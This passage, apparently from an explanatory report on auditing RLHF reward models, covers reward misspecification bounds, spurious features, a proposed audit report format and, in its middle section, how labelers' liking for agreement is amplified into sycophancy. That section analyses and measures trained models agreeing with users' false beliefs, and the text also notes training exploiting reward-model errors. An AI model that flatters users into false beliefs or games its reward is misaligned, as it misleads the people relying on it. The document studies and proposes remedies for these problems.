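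The example relies on huge rewards that almost cancel, which few people would consider plausible. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid such cases, as long as the set still contains the true reward. The problem mainly concerns AI agents that work through long tasks, since developers usually treat a chat answer as a single step.

A third result is that an arbitrarily small change in behavior can correspond to a complete reversal of the reward. Labelers who value the longer answer 0.01 more than the shorter one choose it 50.25% of the time, and labelers who value it 0.01 less choose it 49.75% of the time. The two rewards are opposites, so their distance is 1. But with λ = 0.5, the trained models would give the longer answer 50.5% and 49.5% of the time, and the labelers barely care which answer they get. The distance doesn't depend on the size of the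 rewards, so an auditor should check the trained models' behavior before worrying about this kind of error.

### When a better labeler model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their negative result, mentioned earlier, relies on an invented person whose behavior departs from the observer's model at exactly the actions that appear in the dataset. Real biases are unlikely to coincide so precisely with those actions.

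Their main result limits the error under a condition called strong log-concavity. Write θ for the unknown numbers in the reward. Then

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) · D

D is the KL divergence between what people do and what the assumed model predicts given the true reward, averaged over the situations people reach. The constant c reflects how strongly the data favor one value of θ. Informally, the condition requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. When this condition holds, halving D halves the upper bound on the squared error.

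We can apply this to the earlier example of a fit that left out position. The true gap was 1. The model without position predicted that 73% of labels would favor A, but only 69% did, so D is about 0.004. If we know that no gap is larger than 2, c is about 0.1, and the gap can be off by at most 0.29. The actual error was 0.20. If gaps could be as large as 4, the limit would rise to about 0.68.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who crossed small grids containing lava or landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. On the grids, some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others were shortsighted. In the game, some misjudged the engine's power, and others were still learning. The reward error grew steadily with D, without sudden jumps.

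They also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to crash before reaching pads off to the side because they didn't allow for gravity. They trained a model to imitate these people, then moved the assumed model in steps from near-perfect play toward the imitation. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model got closer to the imitation.

The reward in these tests had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the theory assumes that a single reward fits best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They add that a small difference in θ can mean a large difference in behavior, and that it is unclear how often log-concavity holds. I expect the optimistic result to be a fair guide for an auditor estimating a few numbers, such as a position effect. A neural reward model leaves many more possibilities open, so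 the worst cases are harder to dismiss.

Some modeling errors also do more harm than others. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong type of irrationality harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. For instance, a shortsighted person may head for a small reward because a larger one is too far ahead to notice, and an observer who assumes the person plans well concludes that the larger one isn't worth much more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines observers who are wrong about which options a person could choose. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the observer thinks were available, and the observer infers nearly the opposite reward. A labeler who never scrolled down to the second answer could cause a milder version of this error.

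### How a liking for agreement becomes sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues follow one bias all the way from the labels to the trained model. They study sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. The formula for the trained model then gives

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, exp(r / λ)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers, and it is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/λ) than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on how evenly the starting model's answers are split between agreeing and correcting. If agreeing answers score 1 higher and λ is 0.5, training raises an agreement rate of 50% to 88%, and a rate of 1% to about 7%.

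Comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough when the penalty is strong, but a few very high scores can determine the result when it is weak. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. Starting from an even split, a model trained with λ = 5 agrees slightly less often than before, at 49.5%. With λ = 0.5 it agrees 94% of the time, whereas an auditor who checked only the average scores would predict a decrease.

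In this account, the bias comes from the labels and optimization amplifies it. For the Bradley-Terry formula, Shapira and colleagues measure this bias as the average log-odds that labelers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. If the formula describes the labelers correctly, the reward model favors agreement on average exactly when this number is positive. The number can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of the labels. For example, if they win 60% of the labels on nine pairs out of ten but only 1% on the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.09, and the reward model slightly favors correction.

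A developer can't predict how sycophantic the model will be from an audit of the labels alone. If labelers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the reward gap is 0.2. For a model that starts out agreeing half the time, training with this gap leads to 60% agreement when λ = 0.5 and 88% when λ = 0.1.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or had the user challenge the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

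A reward model then picked the best of several answers from a language model. Picking from more candidates made agreement more common on prompts where the scores favored it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its supervised predecessor. These tests began with finished reward models, so they support the account of amplification but don't show that labelers' liking for agreement caused the gaps.

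The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing on a prompt is

λ · ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/λ) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with a few very high scores, it is 1.36 at λ = 0.5. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this gives the model closest to ordinary training. They haven't tested it, although they cite an experiment from 2024 in which a simpler agreement penalty reduced sycophancy. The method needs software that recognizes false beliefs and agreement with them, and training may exploit that software's mistakes. It also leaves in place any sycophancy the starting model already had.

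They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because people may favor answers that match their own misconceptions. A company could test this fairly cheaply by having someone else label the answers to half of the prompts.

### Measured effects of spurious features

A feature is spurious if it goes along with better answers in the training data but doesn't make them better. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) created such a feature by adding "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers. They then varied how often the phrase marked the correct answer in the test data. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model picked the correct answer 47% of the time, slightly worse than random scoring at 49%.

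In a second test, the reward model had to favor the correct description of each shoe review. In the training data, positive reviews mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. The ordinary model's worst-case accuracy fell to 31%, far below chance, because it had learned this link, which did not hold in the test data.

Their method, CARD, trains a network to split its internal description of a text into a part that depends on the spurious feature and a part that doesn't, then trains the reward model only on the second part. Worst-case accuracy rose to 63% in the first test and 60% in the second. In the second test, however, a reward model trained on both parts reached 55%, so most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the new description rather than the split. The split did help with bias, lowering a measure of the model's reliance on the color and size words from 0.42 to 0.15.

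These experiments used small models with artificial biases, and Ng and colleagues didn't train a language model on the corrected rewards. Their theory also covers cases where the spurious feature is unknown, by using what different labelers have in common. This requires assuming that no spurious feature influences every labeler, because if they all liked padding, for example, it would look like a genuine part of quality.

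The same limit applies to comparing several fits, since all of them may have learned the same bias. Ng and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that combining several reward models reduces exploitation of their errors but doesn't eliminate it.

### What an audit report should state

An audit report should let a reader check each step and see which conclusions depend on which assumptions. The contents below are a proposal. The sample entries show a useful level of detail and are invented, except for those taken from earlier examples.

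| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Assumptions, and who chose them | Screen position and padding have no value. The product team decided this before seeing the labels. |
| Symmetries | The labels don't fix the level of rewards for each prompt. Explanation and length can trade weight because they nearly always go together. |
| Recovery ranges | With simulated labelers, position effects from 0 to 1 came back within 0.1. Individual learning rates did not come back reliably. |
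| Confusion matrix | The comparison always recognized pure noise but mistook drift for noise 60% of the time. |
| Tests on real labels | Labelers repeated 75% of their choices after a week. Accuracy on undisputed pairs did not fall during a session. |
| Spread of behavior across equally good fits | With λ = 0.5, the trained model chose a padded answer over a short one between 50% and 93% of the time. |

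With the last entry, the report should state the starting model, the value of λ, the prompts, and how much worse a fit could be and still count as equally good. If the company later changes the starting model or λ, it should repeat the comparison, because the same reward functions can then produce a wider or narrower spread.

There is no agreed pass mark for any of these items, such as how closely a fit must recover the simulated values or how much the trained models may differ. A spread of ten percentage points might be acceptable for the length of casual replies but not for whether a model corrects a mistake about a drug dose. The company should therefore set its own limits for each use before it sees the results, and publish them with its reasons.
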